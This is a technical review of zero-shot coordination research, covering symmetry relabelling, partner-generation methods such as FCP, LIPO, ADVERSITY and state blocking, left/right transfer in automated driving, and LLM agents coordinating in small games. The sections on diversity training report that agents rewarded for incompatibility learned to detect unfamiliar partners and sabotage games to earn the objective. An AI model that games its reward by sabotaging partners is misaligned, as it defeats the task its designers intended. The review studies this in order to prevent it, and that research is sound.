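*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports a score of 116.8 with the same ingredient relabelling, and attributes the gain to a change in how each agent's view is framed. The original set-up showed an agent's limited view at its place on a map of the whole kitchen, while the new one uses a cropped view with the agent always at the centre. With the map, agents developed conventions tied to fixed positions in the kitchen, which relabelling the ingredients did not disrupt. The paper treats the two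 scores as not directly comparable, so the difference of nearly 70 points is only a rough guide to the harm done by the map view.

It is also unclear how much relabelling contributed to the higher score. With the new framing, ordinary self-play agents already averaged 104.2 ± 17.8 in cross-play, compared with 116.8 ± 10.9 for other-play and 125.3 ± 14.4 for high-entropy training. The error ranges overlap too much to rank the three methods.

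SBA has the same weakness. Suppose drivers differ in which side they take and in whether flashing their lights means "go ahead" or "wait for me". There are four combinations, but a list that contains just the left-right flip produces only two of them from any one partner. If all the training partners flash to mean "go ahead", the newcomer never practises with a driver who means the opposite. Changing how agents see the game can discourage new agents from forming such conventions, but it doesn't help a newcomer whose partners already have them.

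### Using these methods with SBA

The agents in this section mostly learn to do without arbitrary conventions, whereas SBA prepares a newcomer for partners who already have them. In the game with the stop option, for example, a driver trained with a high entropy bonus stops whenever it meets another driver, even in a country where everyone keeps right.

An equivariant agent can still follow local customs, like the driver who tosses a coin and then copies. An averaged network could therefore serve as SBA's newcomer if it trained with frozen partners. It would need no flipping, but it would have to run once for every relabelling at each move, whereas SBA runs the network only once. Muglich and colleagues suggest using their networks for ad hoc teamwork but leave this to future work.

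Learned relabellings could supply the list that SBA needs, but SBA would have to relabel the partners instead of the newcomer. It currently relabels the newcomer, which is valid because an exact symmetry leaves every team's score unchanged. An expected return symmetry guarantees this only for the best self-play teams, not for a newcomer paired with a partner from another team. Muglich and colleagues name ad hoc teamwork as a direction for later work.

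High-entropy training is less useful for producing SBA's practice partners, because if it succeeds, the partners are equivariant and flipping them adds nothing. Training with a low entropy coefficient is more promising. The four-player agents that Forkel and colleagues trained at 0.01 were skilled but had strong conventions of their own. Flipping such agents would add variety to the extent that their conventions depend on colour.

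## 2021 to 2026: partners that no relabelling can produce

Flipping a driver who keeps right produces one who keeps left but brakes just as late and leaves the same gap to the car in front. Flipping cannot turn a reckless driver into a cautious one, so a newcomer that has to cope with both needs practice partners from another source.

### What flipping leaves out

Mathematicians call the set of all relabelled versions of a policy its orbit:

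Orb(π) = { φ(π) : φ in Φ }

Because symmetries can be combined and undone, the orbits of two policies are either identical or have no policies in common. SBA flips the conventions of training partners, so it reaches only the orbits of the partners it starts with. However long training lasts, it produces at most |Φ| versions of each partner.

All teams in an orbit share the properties that relabelling preserves, such as self-play score. Recolouring an expert Hanabi team therefore gives up to 119 other expert teams, but never a team of beginners.

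The two-meeting driving game is small enough to count. A driver who never randomises chooses a side for the first meeting and a reply to each of the two things it might see there, which makes 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 policies. The flip sorts them into four orbits of two:

| Kind of driver | Side taken at the second meeting |
|---|---|
| Fixed | the driver's own first side |
| Switcher | the opposite of the driver's own first side |
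| Copier | the side the other car took |
| Contrarian | the side the other car did not take |

Flipping a fixed driver produces the other fixed driver but none of the remaining six. A newcomer that practised with both fixed drivers learns to copy the side its partner took at the first meeting, which earns 1.5 on average with either of them. With a switcher, it earns 0.5 on average at the first meeting and always clashes at the second. It could have averaged 1.5 by taking the side the switcher had not used at the first meeting.

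Forkel and colleagues' game with the stop option has the same gap. Swapping left and right leaves "always stop" unchanged, so flipping drivers who pick a side will never produce one who always stops.

### Experts and their earlier selves

The training process itself is an easy source of different partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 self-play agents for the cooking game Overcooked, each from a different random start. They saved a copy of each agent before training, halfway to its final reward, and at the end of training. They then froze all 96 copies and trained a best response to them, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). The different starts are meant to supply different conventions, such as passing on the left or on the right, and the earlier copies to supply different levels of skill.

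These are the average numbers of soups delivered per episode, across five kitchens:

| Partner in the test | FCP | Without early versions | Without early versions, but with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program imitating human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The last row is unsurprising, since FCP had practised with untrained agents. The first row is better evidence, because the training population included no agents that imitate people, yet the early versions, which flipping could not have produced, still more than doubled the deliveries.

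In an online study with 114 people, FCP agents also delivered more soups than agents from the three rival training methods, and people preferred them as partners. This may be partly because FCP agents had less rigid habits. In kitchens with two cooking pots, they used their favourite pot about 55% of the time, compared with about 57% for people, while the rival agents strongly favoured one pot.

FCP still depends on what self-play happens to discover. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, so every partner in the population makes it. If a person who dislikes onions starts on tomato soup, the FCP agent spoils it. FCP also did badly in OvercookedV2, where cooks have to convey hidden information. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces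 results from the benchmark's original study, in which FCP agents from separate runs averaged between 1 and 46 points, depending on the kitchen. Even with copies of themselves they scored only 22 to 95, while ordinary self-play teams scored 145 to 195.

### Rewarding partners for clashing

Another approach is to ask for variety directly. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, proposed a method called LIPO. It rewards partners for playing well with their own team and badly with the others. For a new team π_B and an existing team π_A, the goal is to maximise

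J(π_B) − λ · XP(π_A, π_B)

where λ sets how much incompatibility is worth. If A always keeps right, a second right-hand team scores 1 − λ and a left-hand team scores 1, so B learns to keep left. But a flip would have produced that team for nothing.

In the game with the stop option, the same objective fails to find the cautious driver, because it rewards incompatibility and a driver who always stops is compatible with every partner. If A keeps right, a team that keeps left scores 2 + 2λ, while a team that always stops scores 1 − λ.

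*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) found a worse problem in practice. Partners trained in this way work out whether they are playing with their own team and, if not, sabotage the game, for instance by playing cards that cannot go on any stack. This produces the low cross-play scores that the training objective rewards, but a newcomer has nothing to learn from such partners because no reply would help.

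Cui and colleagues' own method, ADVERSITY, prevents sabotage by hiding who the partner is. It starts from an existing agent and trains a new one to differ from it:

1. At each turn, a random draw decides whether the learner's next partner is the existing agent or the learner itself.
2. The program redraws the hidden cards to fit the partner. If the existing agent was drawn, it assumes that this agent made all the earlier moves. Otherwise it uses the assumptions of off-belief learning.
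3. Points earned with the existing agent count against the learner, and points earned with itself count in its favour.

The learner cannot infer the draw from its history, so it cannot play badly only with unfamiliar partners. The method needs a game like Hanabi, in which players take turns and everyone sees every move.

ADVERSITY also aims to produce partners that don't break symmetries, because Cui and colleagues consider it unreasonable for a teammate to use arbitrary codes. If it succeeds, the partners differ only in ways that flipping can't reproduce.

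Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) proposed a different remedy, CoMeDi, in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. CoMeDi trains partners one at a time and tries to make the situations they encounter with unfamiliar agents resemble those they encounter with their own team. According to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025), training partners one at a time is more stable than training the whole population at once, as LIPO does. In an Overcooked study with people, only CoMeDi's agents beat the average score of 3.25 that participants reached with an expert human (p = 0.045).

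### Partners that are somebody's best reply

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which CoMeDi agents still sabotaged partners they had not trained with. In one small Overcooked kitchen, the agents stood in front of the plates so that such a partner could not serve any soup.

Lauffer and colleagues rule out such behaviour by requiring the partner's policy to be a best response to at least one policy that a teammate might have. Keeping left meets this condition because it is the best response to a driver who also keeps left, but parking across both lanes is not a best response to any driver.

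To enforce the condition, rational policy gradient gives each partner a training companion called a manipulator. The partner is trained only to score well with its manipulator, apart from a little practice with the other partners. The manipulator is trained for the adversarial goal, such as low scores between partners, which it can achieve only by changing what its partner learns. Its updates are based on how a change in its own behaviour would alter the partner's next learning step. The manipulators are discarded after training.

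These are the results in the small kitchen:

| Training method | With own team | With the other partners |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Rewarding incompatibility alone | 240 | 1.25 |
| Rewarding incompatibility, with rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 |

Most of the apparent variety in the first two rows is sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues conclude from the third row that this kitchen has very little real variety. That seems too strong, because they also used their method to search for a sensible partner that a self-play agent would play badly with, and found one that cut the agent's score from 240 to 4.6. The self-play agent relied on both cooks circling the kitchen clockwise, and the new partner went anticlockwise. So the kitchen allows conflicting conventions, but good players don't have to depend on them. A mirror flip could have produced the anticlockwise partner only if the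 kitchen were its own mirror image.

The same method can train more robust agents. In a coin-collecting game where players can't see each other, a self-play agent's score fell from 0.98 to 0.16 under the most damaging rational attack. The score of an agent trained with rational adversaries fell only from 0.93 to 0.84. The Hanabi tests used three or four colours instead of five, so the method's value in the full game is less clear.

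### Other kitchens and blocked places

Cross-environment cooperation (CEC), published by Jha, Carvalho and colleagues in 2025, varies the task instead of the partners. Agents practise in many automatically altered kitchens. A route memorised in one kitchen is useless in the next, so training favours general habits such as getting out of the way.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get a similar effect without rebuilding the kitchen. They pick a state s̃ from earlier play and penalise a partner for coming near it:

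new reward = R − α / (distance from s̃ + ε)

Here α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small constant that keeps it finite. The partner still has to complete the task, so it learns another way to do it. Penalising the right-hand lane teaches a driver to keep left. If the state includes speed, penalising high speeds teaches a driver to be cautious, which no flip could achieve.

Blocking something essential, such as the place where cooks collect plates, would only produce useless partners. The program therefore estimates ΔV, the amount by which blocking a state lowers the achievable score, and picks states to block with probability proportional to exp(−β · ΔV). It raises β from 0 to 1 during training, so the most harmful blocks become less likely. The newcomer trains half the time with blocked partners and half with copies of itself, and receives no information about which states are blocked.

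Kang and colleagues compared the methods in Overcooked, with ten runs each. The scores are for agents from separate runs:

| Kitchen | Self-play | FCP | CEC | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

CEC needed 3 billion training steps, a hundred times as many as the others in the table. But Kang and colleagues tuned their own method separately for each environment and ran the other methods from their official code, which may have widened the gap. In Counter Circuit, removing blocked partners from training cut the score from 168 to 38, and removing copies cut it to 69. In a test with 40 people, state blocking scored highest in all five kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery.

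Its most striking result is in a task that relabelling might also solve. Four agents start on the same square and have to reach four different goals, which they can share out in 4! = 24 ways. Because they start together, swapping the agents turns any of these assignments into any other. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own team but 77 with strangers. FCP agents scored 236 with strangers, and state-blocked agents scored 957. The comparison includes no method based on symmetry, so it can't show whether state blocking beats flipping on this kind of task.

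### Human-like partners

Human conventions fit SBA's assumptions poorly. They aren't spread evenly over the relabellings, as red traffic lights show, and many have a meaning that a thoughtful stranger could work out. In Hanabi, experienced players use the "finesse": a player plays a card that nobody has hinted at, because the teammate's hint makes sense only if that card is playable. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* finds that such unhinted cards dominate the human conventions it measures, while the conventions of off-belief agents mostly involve cards whose rank or full identity the player already knows. A finesse works the same way in every colour, so recolouring a partner who uses it produces the same partner.

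The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* tests agents with partners modelled on people. Its designers collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, where players follow a shared set of techniques called the H-Group conventions. They released only 3,079 of these games, to encourage methods that need little human data. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* notes that the released two-player games leave out scores below 13 and games that ended in a third mistake, and that they average 23.45 points, compared with 18.52 in its own collection from the site. A program trained on the released games therefore gets few examples of how people recover when a game goes badly.

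The designers built the test partners in two steps. They first trained networks to imitate the full set of human games. The imitators were fragile, and in three-player games among themselves they lost all their lives about 71% of the time. The designers then improved them by self-play while penalising departures from the imitator:

loss = (1 − λ) · (self-play loss) + λ · D(imitator, new policy)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's choices differ from the imitator's. This training cut the share of three-player games lost to about 0.3%, but it made the partners slightly less like people. The two-player partners' top choice matches the human move 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for the imitators they started from. They give hints about as often as people do and know about as much about the cards they play. The designers leave games between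 these partners and real people to future work.

Entrants play 1,000 games through a server and never get the partners themselves. These were the standings in June 2025, with 0 for a game in which the team lost all its lives:

| Method | Human games used | Two players, mean | Two players, median | Three players, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | 22 | not tested |
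| Best response to an imitator | released games | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 |
| FCP | none | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | none | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 |
| Imitation, then self-play | released games | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | none | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 |
| Imitation only | released games | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 |

DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played only 100 games. FCP had 144 practice partners (36 agents at four stages each) but did no better on average than other-play. Other-play also raised scores in an early test with people. Its median is five points above its mean, which suggests that it usually did well but lost many games outright. A best response to an imitator trained on the full data scored 22.59 in two-player games, so more human games would raise that method's score by about three points. SBA is not in the table.

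Chirra and colleagues tested newer agents with the two-player partners in November 2026. Level 4 off-belief agents scored 19.70 this time, so the two sets of results shouldn't be compared directly. Agents trained with a high entropy bonus coordinate almost perfectly with one another, but they scored 11.64, no better than the 13.60 of ordinary self-play agents. Agreeing with other programs about what to avoid evidently doesn't teach an agent what people mean. An agent trained using a written description of the human conventions scored highest, at 21.75.

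### Flipping and partner generation together

Flipping and partner generation mostly complement each other. Generation finds new orbits, and flipping then produces the other members of each orbit. Without flipping, training reaches those members only by chance. If every training run were equally likely to settle on any of the 120 colourings of the same Hanabi code, collecting them all would take about 644 runs on average. With flipping, one run is enough, and the rest can be used to train partners who differ in skill, caution or the use of ranks.

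Hammond and colleagues have already tested part of the combination. Their six SAD partners are in effect a small FCP population without the early versions of each partner, and recolouring them raised scores with unfamiliar SAD agents. The other comparisons do not combine the two ideas. The human-like Hanabi challenge includes FCP and other-play as separate methods, and the tests of rational policy gradient and state blocking do not compare them with any symmetry method.

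How much flipping would add depends on the partners. An untrained agent acts almost at random, so its flipped copy is hardly different, while a fully trained self-play agent may depend heavily on colour. For agents that imitate people, relabellings would have to be sampled with unequal probabilities. A direct test would be to train two best responses to the same FCP population in Hanabi, one with recoloured partners and one without, and enter both in the human-like challenge.

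## 2023 to 2026: automated driving on the left and on the right

The driving game takes place on an unmarked road, so swapping left and right leaves the game unchanged. Real roads have lanes, arrows and signs that already determine which side to drive on. Mirroring a street in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, produces a different street, where traffic keeps right. The flip therefore maps one driving task to a different one, and its usefulness depends on how closely a mirrored Singapore resembles a real city where traffic keeps right, such as Boston.

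### What a mirror keeps

| Feature | Right-hand city, mirrored | Real left-hand places |
|---|---|---|
| Lanes | Traffic keeps left | The same |
| Turning across oncoming traffic | A right turn, giving way to oncoming cars | The same |
| Roundabouts | Cars go round clockwise | The same |
| Turning at a red light | The American right turn on red becomes a left turn on red | London prohibits turns on red |
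| Crossroads without signs | The German rule "give way to the right" becomes "give way to the left" | Australian drivers also give way to the right |
| Writing on signs | Reads backwards | Reads normally |

Mirroring a driving scene preserves most of its geometry and most rules about who goes first, but often not the rules that legislators chose separately. Some of these also vary among places that drive on the right. For example, drivers may turn right on red in San Francisco but not in New York City. Driving habits vary too. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) mentions the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left across oncoming traffic just as the light goes green. Mirroring also flips the car, including its steering wheel and cameras, whereas a real car shipped abroad keeps its original layout.

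### How much the side of the road explains

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, measured how far a mirror helps. They trained one simulated driver to imitate 3,200 recorded scenes from Boston and another to imitate 3,200 from Singapore. They then tested each driver at home, in the other city, and in a mirrored copy of the other city. These are the shares of attempts in which a car reached its goal within a nine-second scene:

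| Trained in | Home city | Other city | Other city, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Singapore | 55.5% | 36.7% | 38.2% |

Mirroring closed only 13% of the gap to the home score for the Boston driver and 8% for the Singapore driver, so the side of the road is not the only difference between the cities. Off-road driving played a part in 36% of the Boston driver's attempts in Singapore, and collisions in only 4%. Singapore's lanes are often narrower than Boston's, and mirroring doesn't change their width.

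Wrong-side errors did occur. In one scene, two cars controlled by the Boston driver each drifted right and met head-on. But these drivers fail almost half the time even in the city where they were trained, so a more competent driver might lose a larger share of its performance when the side changes.

Practice on the new city's map helped far more than mirroring. Wang and colleagues' method, NOMAD, starts with the Boston driver and has copies of it drive together on simulated Singapore roads. A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road, and a further penalty discourages it from straying far from the Boston driver's habits. The method uses no recordings of how people drive in Singapore, yet success there rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on when training stopped. Gains were similar for transfer between Boston and Pittsburgh, which both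 keep right, so most of the benefit can't come from correcting which side of the road the car drives on.

Mirroring camera images brings further problems. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) trained two networks, PilotNet and ResNet, to predict steering angles from images of American roads. They tested the networks on Australian highways, with and without extra training on 30,000 local images. The table gives the mean squared error, so 344 corresponds to a typical error of about 19 degrees and 3.51 to about 2 degrees.

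| Training images | PilotNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| American | 344 | 360 |
| American, mirrored | 930 | 824 |
| American, then Australian | 4.17 | 4.18 |
| American mirrored, then Australian | 3.51 | 3.88 |

Training on mirrored images before local training lowered the final error by 16% for PilotNet and 7% for ResNet. Without local training, the mirrored images made predictions much worse. Mehraban and colleagues blame this on features that mirroring distorts, such as signs, text and the car's position in its lane.

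A simpler possible cause is that the steering angles kept their original sign when the images were flipped. Mirroring turns a left bend into a right bend, so the angle must change sign too, or the network learns to steer the wrong way. The paper describes flipping the images but doesn't mention the angles. Unchanged angles would fit PilotNet's results after mirrored training, where the predicted angle tended to fall as the correct angle rose (a slope of −0.47, where 1 would be ideal). But the slope was also negative without mirroring, at −0.18, so the evidence isn't conclusive. A symmetry has to relabel actions together with observations, and flipping the images relabels only the observations.

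### Reading the side from the map

A driver that follows the direction of its lane may not need mirrored practice. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers entirely by self-play on digital maps, without imitating human driving. The maps' lane geometry determines which side traffic uses, and the drivers lose points for going against their lane's direction.

One driving model was trained only on maps of American cities. In Singapore it scored 0.747 for realism, a measure of how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic, while a model whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748. Wu and colleagues conclude that the American-trained model had learned to follow the lanes instead of keeping to a fixed side.

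They credit this mainly to randomising the cars' handling and the rewards during training, but they don't report a version trained without it. The map alone may explain the result. In right-hand cities, "keep right" and "follow the lane" earn the same reward, but only the second rule still works in Singapore, and the map makes it easy to learn. The test is also gentle, because the cars start where recorded cars had been, already on the left, and drive for only eight seconds.

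Wang and colleagues' test cars also started on the correct side, yet extra self-play in Boston prepared them for Singapore much less well than self-play on Singapore's own map did. One possible reason is that their reward has no term for lane direction. Another is that drivers with similar realism scores can differ in how often they reach their goals. In Singapore, their Boston-trained driver scored 0.680 for realism and their Singapore-trained driver 0.701, but the success rates were 42% and 55%. Wu and colleagues don't report how often cars reached their goals in the transfer tests, so near-equal realism doesn't establish that the American-trained driver was equally good at reaching its goals in Singapore.

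*ScenePilot-4K* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret both images and text, includes a test in which models train on data from countries that drive on the right, such as China and the United States, and are tested on data from countries that drive on the left, such as Japan and Britain. The drop in score will also reflect the other differences between those countries. In a separate test, models train on Chinese data and are tested on American roads, where the driving side stays the same. Comparing the two drops would give a better idea of how much the side matters.

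### Telling the car where it is

In SBA's setting, a newcomer has to infer its partner's convention from how the partner behaves. But a car can usually use its location to look up which side to drive on before it meets another car, which is worth half a point in the two-meeting driving game.

Knowing the location also makes symmetry more useful. Without it, an equivariant driver has to choose its first side at random. Let g be a label for the local side, and let φ(g) be the opposite label. The condition for treating the two sides alike becomes

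π(φ(a) | φ(τ), φ(g)) = π(a | τ, g)

The rule "keep to the side named by g" meets this condition without a random choice. A developer could therefore train one network on both original and mirrored recordings, as long as each mirrored recording has the opposite label. If the label stayed the same, the network would learn that both sides are correct in the same place.

Zhu and colleagues built a driving model called AnyD that predicts the car's path over the next 2.5 seconds. Its inputs are a camera image, the car's speed, a command such as "turn left", and a location label that names the city instead of the side of the road. The data came from 11 cities, of which only Singapore has traffic on the left.

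Adding the label and two new training objectives cut the average distance between the network's path and the human driver's from 1.16 to 1.05 metres. In Singapore the distance fell from 1.10 to 1.03 metres, but two older designs without a label did slightly better there, at 1.01 and 1.02. All of these networks had trained on images from Singapore, so they could presumably recognise a left-hand road from the images alone. These figures therefore don't show that a network needs a label to handle the change of side. The label may help more with rules that aren't visible in the image, such as whether a car may turn on red.

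In a second test, Zhu and colleagues had the program drive a car through three towns in the CARLA simulator, one of which they had changed to left-hand traffic. AnyD raised the driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, from 0.36 to 0.50. They report that the rival program had trouble driving on the left. But one of the other towns had more aggressive traffic, and the two programs differed in design, so the gain doesn't measure the value of knowing which side to drive on.

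A label says nothing about a place that was missing from the training data. For such cases, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, proposed consulting the local driver's handbook. Their system, LLaDA, works as follows:

1. It receives the driver's plan, such as "turn right", and a description of anything unexpected, such as another driver honking.
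2. The language model GPT-4 picks out one or two keywords, and the program finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them.
3. GPT-4 revises the plan to fit those paragraphs.

LLaDA is suited to traffic rules that can't be adapted correctly by swapping left and right. For example, it advises against a plan to turn right on red in New York City unless a sign permits the turn.

LLaDA's advice improved planned driving paths only slightly. Li and colleagues trained a path planner on recordings from Singapore and tested it on recordings from Boston. With the advice, the average error fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. They give no result for a planner trained in Boston, so it is unclear how much room there was for improvement. They also tested the planner only by comparing its paths with recordings, without letting it drive.

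Instructions about sides are also easy to get backwards. "Left-hand drive" describes a car with its steering wheel on the left, which suits roads where traffic keeps right. One of Li and colleagues' captions wrongly assigns right-hand traffic to Singapore and left-hand traffic to California, though it also quotes the correct advice to keep left in Singapore.

### Companies that have changed sides

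Wayve, a British company, developed its driving software on roads where traffic keeps left and began testing it in San Francisco in late 2024. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the software adapted to the United States with 500 hours of American driving data, collected over eight weeks. This result comes from Wayve itself. Autonomous Vehicle International describes the software's performance as "approaching" the British level, while EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that it reached that level.

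In the 500 hours, the software learned much more than how to drive on the other side of the road. Autonomous Vehicle International's list includes American road signs, merging onto freeways, right turns on red, and left turns across oncoming traffic. Only the last of these mirrors something British drivers do every day, which is to turn right across oncoming traffic. The software had to learn to turn on red from scratch, because British drivers may not do so in either direction. By June 2025, Wayve (2025) was presenting its software as a single model that could work across continents and "driving cultures".

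Waymo expanded from right-hand traffic in the United States to left-hand traffic in Tokyo and London. According to The Robot Report, taxi drivers in Tokyo were to start by driving Waymo's cars manually to map seven districts. For London, Waymo first tested its cars on a closed course while trained local drivers covered tens of thousands of miles on public roads (Waymo, 2026). The company used the data they recorded to train its software in a simulated London. In April 2026 it began letting the software drive on London's streets, with a specialist behind the wheel.

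This preparation resembles Wang and colleagues' practice on a map of the new city, but adds local human driving. Waymo's announcement gives a safety comparison for its 170 million driverless miles in the United States but none for London. Koopman reports in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* that Waymo also spent months working with the police and ambulance services, which mirrored data could not replace.

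### What the location leaves open

On British lanes too narrow for two cars to pass, drivers pull into a passing place if it is on their left and wait opposite it if it is on their right. This left-right rule determines where each car should stop, but often not which driver should stop or reverse. Each driver has to judge from the other car's speed and position whether its driver means to give way.

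The Pittsburgh left is similar. The manoeuvre is more likely in Pittsburgh, but the location alone doesn't show whether the driver opposite is about to try it. Even keeping to the correct side of the road can only be strongly expected, because a visitor may drive on the wrong side by mistake. An automated car should start from the local rule and still react to an oncoming car that breaks it.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that self-play doesn't fully prepare drivers for such encounters. When they replaced the other cars with recordings of human traffic, their drivers reached their goals less often. The researchers suspect the drivers had learned to merge and yield in ways that relied on the other car cooperating. But recorded cars can't react, so the test may exaggerate the difficulty of driving among people.

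Pairing drivers from different training runs didn't reveal the problem. In Singapore, one set of drivers succeeded 94.3% of the time both with copies of themselves and with drivers from other runs. All of the drivers had first been trained to imitate Boston traffic and stayed close to that behavior, so they probably shared many habits, which cross-play can't detect.

Flipped partners wouldn't supply the missing practice, since a driver who insists on going first still does so in the mirror.

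## 2026: agreeing during play or through shared instructions

Drivers who meet on a narrow lane often settle who gives way by watching each other. Methods for zero-shot coordination mostly rely on a safe option instead, such as stopping, but some tasks have no safe option. If two strangers must pick the same one of five interchangeable cards without first learning anything about each other, no method can raise their chance of success above one in five. To do better, they must get some sign of what the other intends, or already share something, such as a language or a set of instructions.

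### Watching where the partner looks

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* studies this problem with a small game, the Card Alignment Game. Two players face the same five cards. For seven steps each player points at cards, and at the eighth each privately picks one. The pair earns 1 point if the picks match and 0 otherwise. Pointing alone doesn't help, because neither player sees where the other points.

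Self-play agents always match their training partners, for instance by always picking green, but they match strangers only 20% of the time. Other-play, which here relabels both colours and positions, removes habits like "pick green" without replacing them, so its agents score 0.2 with everyone. High-entropy training does no better with strangers.

The paper's own method, MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming), lets each agent see what its partner is attending to. An attention map shows how much weight an agent's network gives to each region of the image. Training adds four steps to ordinary self-play:

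1. Draw a separate random relabelling for each agent, as in other-play.
2. At each step, give agent i the map Aⱼ that its partner j produced one step earlier, translated into i's labels as φᵢ(φⱼ⁻¹(Aⱼ)).
3. Use an object detector to find the relevant objects, and add up each agent's attention over each object e to get a share pᵢ(e).
4. Train each agent to attend to the objects that its partner will attend to next.

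The last step adds this penalty to the usual learning objective:

L = − average over agents and steps of Σ over e of qⱼ(e) · log pᵢ(e)

The target qⱼ(e) is proportional to ηᵈ, where d is the number of steps until the partner next attends mainly to object e and η is a number below 1. The target is therefore larger for objects that the partner will attend to sooner.

Over 48 training runs, MATE agents averaged 0.872 with the partners they trained with and 0.823 with partners they had not trained with. Both agents' attention gradually settled on one card, which they then picked. Without other-play, agents went back to conventions that only training partners shared, scoring perfectly in self-play and at chance in cross-play. Removing either the partner's attention map or the penalty also reduced cross-play to chance, so seeing a partner's attention did not help agents coordinate with new partners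 until training tied that attention to objects.

MATE had information that the other methods lacked, so the result doesn't show that it plays the same game better. If players could see each other's pointing, they would be playing Haller and Crawford's repeated matching game, where two players with five options can guarantee a match within three rounds and then stay on that card. By that standard, 0.823 could be higher.

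The benefits are smaller in richer tasks. In a foraging game, two agents have 50 steps to collect eight apples, and collecting each apple takes both agents. MATE scored 0.446 with strangers, compared with 0.229 for self-play. In the OvercookedV2 kitchen where only one cook sees the recipe, MATE scored 132.2 ± 3.0, about 7 points more than high-entropy training and 15 more than other-play, but either lead could be due to chance. The cooks' views overlapped in only 262 of 400 steps, so they often could not share attention.

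MATE needs the object detector only during training, but it needs the partner's attention map during play too. A car from another maker would have to transmit one, and a human partner would need something like an eye tracker. The tests used only AI partners trained by the same method.

### Agents that can read

Language models can also use the names of things to coordinate. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this in nine small games. Some models acted as text agents, which read the situation and choose each move. Others acted as code agents, which read the rules once and write a program for both seats.

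Five models wrote programs: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Their instructions said that the programs would play with independently written ones. These are average scores in four of the games:

| Game | Safe option | Both seats from one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-and-dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
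| Ten rounds of a similar game | 50 | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 8 | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi, made symmetric | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

In the first two games, programs by different models did far worse than if they had always taken the safe option. The last row shows that names can also help. In Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or 2 and plays A, B or C, which the second player sees. The symmetric version has two equally good codes, so a method that avoids arbitrary choices would earn only 8 points. Most programs instead paired A with 1 and C with 2, following alphabetical and numerical order. In the original version, only the reverse pairing earns the full 10 points, so some programs missed the best code because they followed the order of the names.

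Alphabetical order is also fragile. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat). Some programs treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which reversed the code that others had chosen.

Text agents had similar trouble. In one cat-and-dog episode, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice, who sees the animal. It wrote that there was "no inherent reason" to prefer either signal, but then chose "on" for cat as the usual reading. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention. Alice could have earned a safe 5 points by removing the wall to show Bob the animal. If Bob always guesses and reads her signal correctly with probability c, signalling earns 10c − 10(1 − c) = 20c − 10 points on average, which is more than 5 only if c is above ¾.

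When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that it was playing with a copy of itself, it removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, even though an identical partner ought to find the same signal natural. It turned the light on almost every time, whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light.

Stronger models and longer reasoning had mixed effects. Qwen3-14B found the safe strategy, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 with low reasoning effort to 0.86 with high effort, because it more often assumed a convention that its partner didn't share. For newer models, the table shows how often Alice removed the wall:

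| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 11% |

### What stands out to a language model

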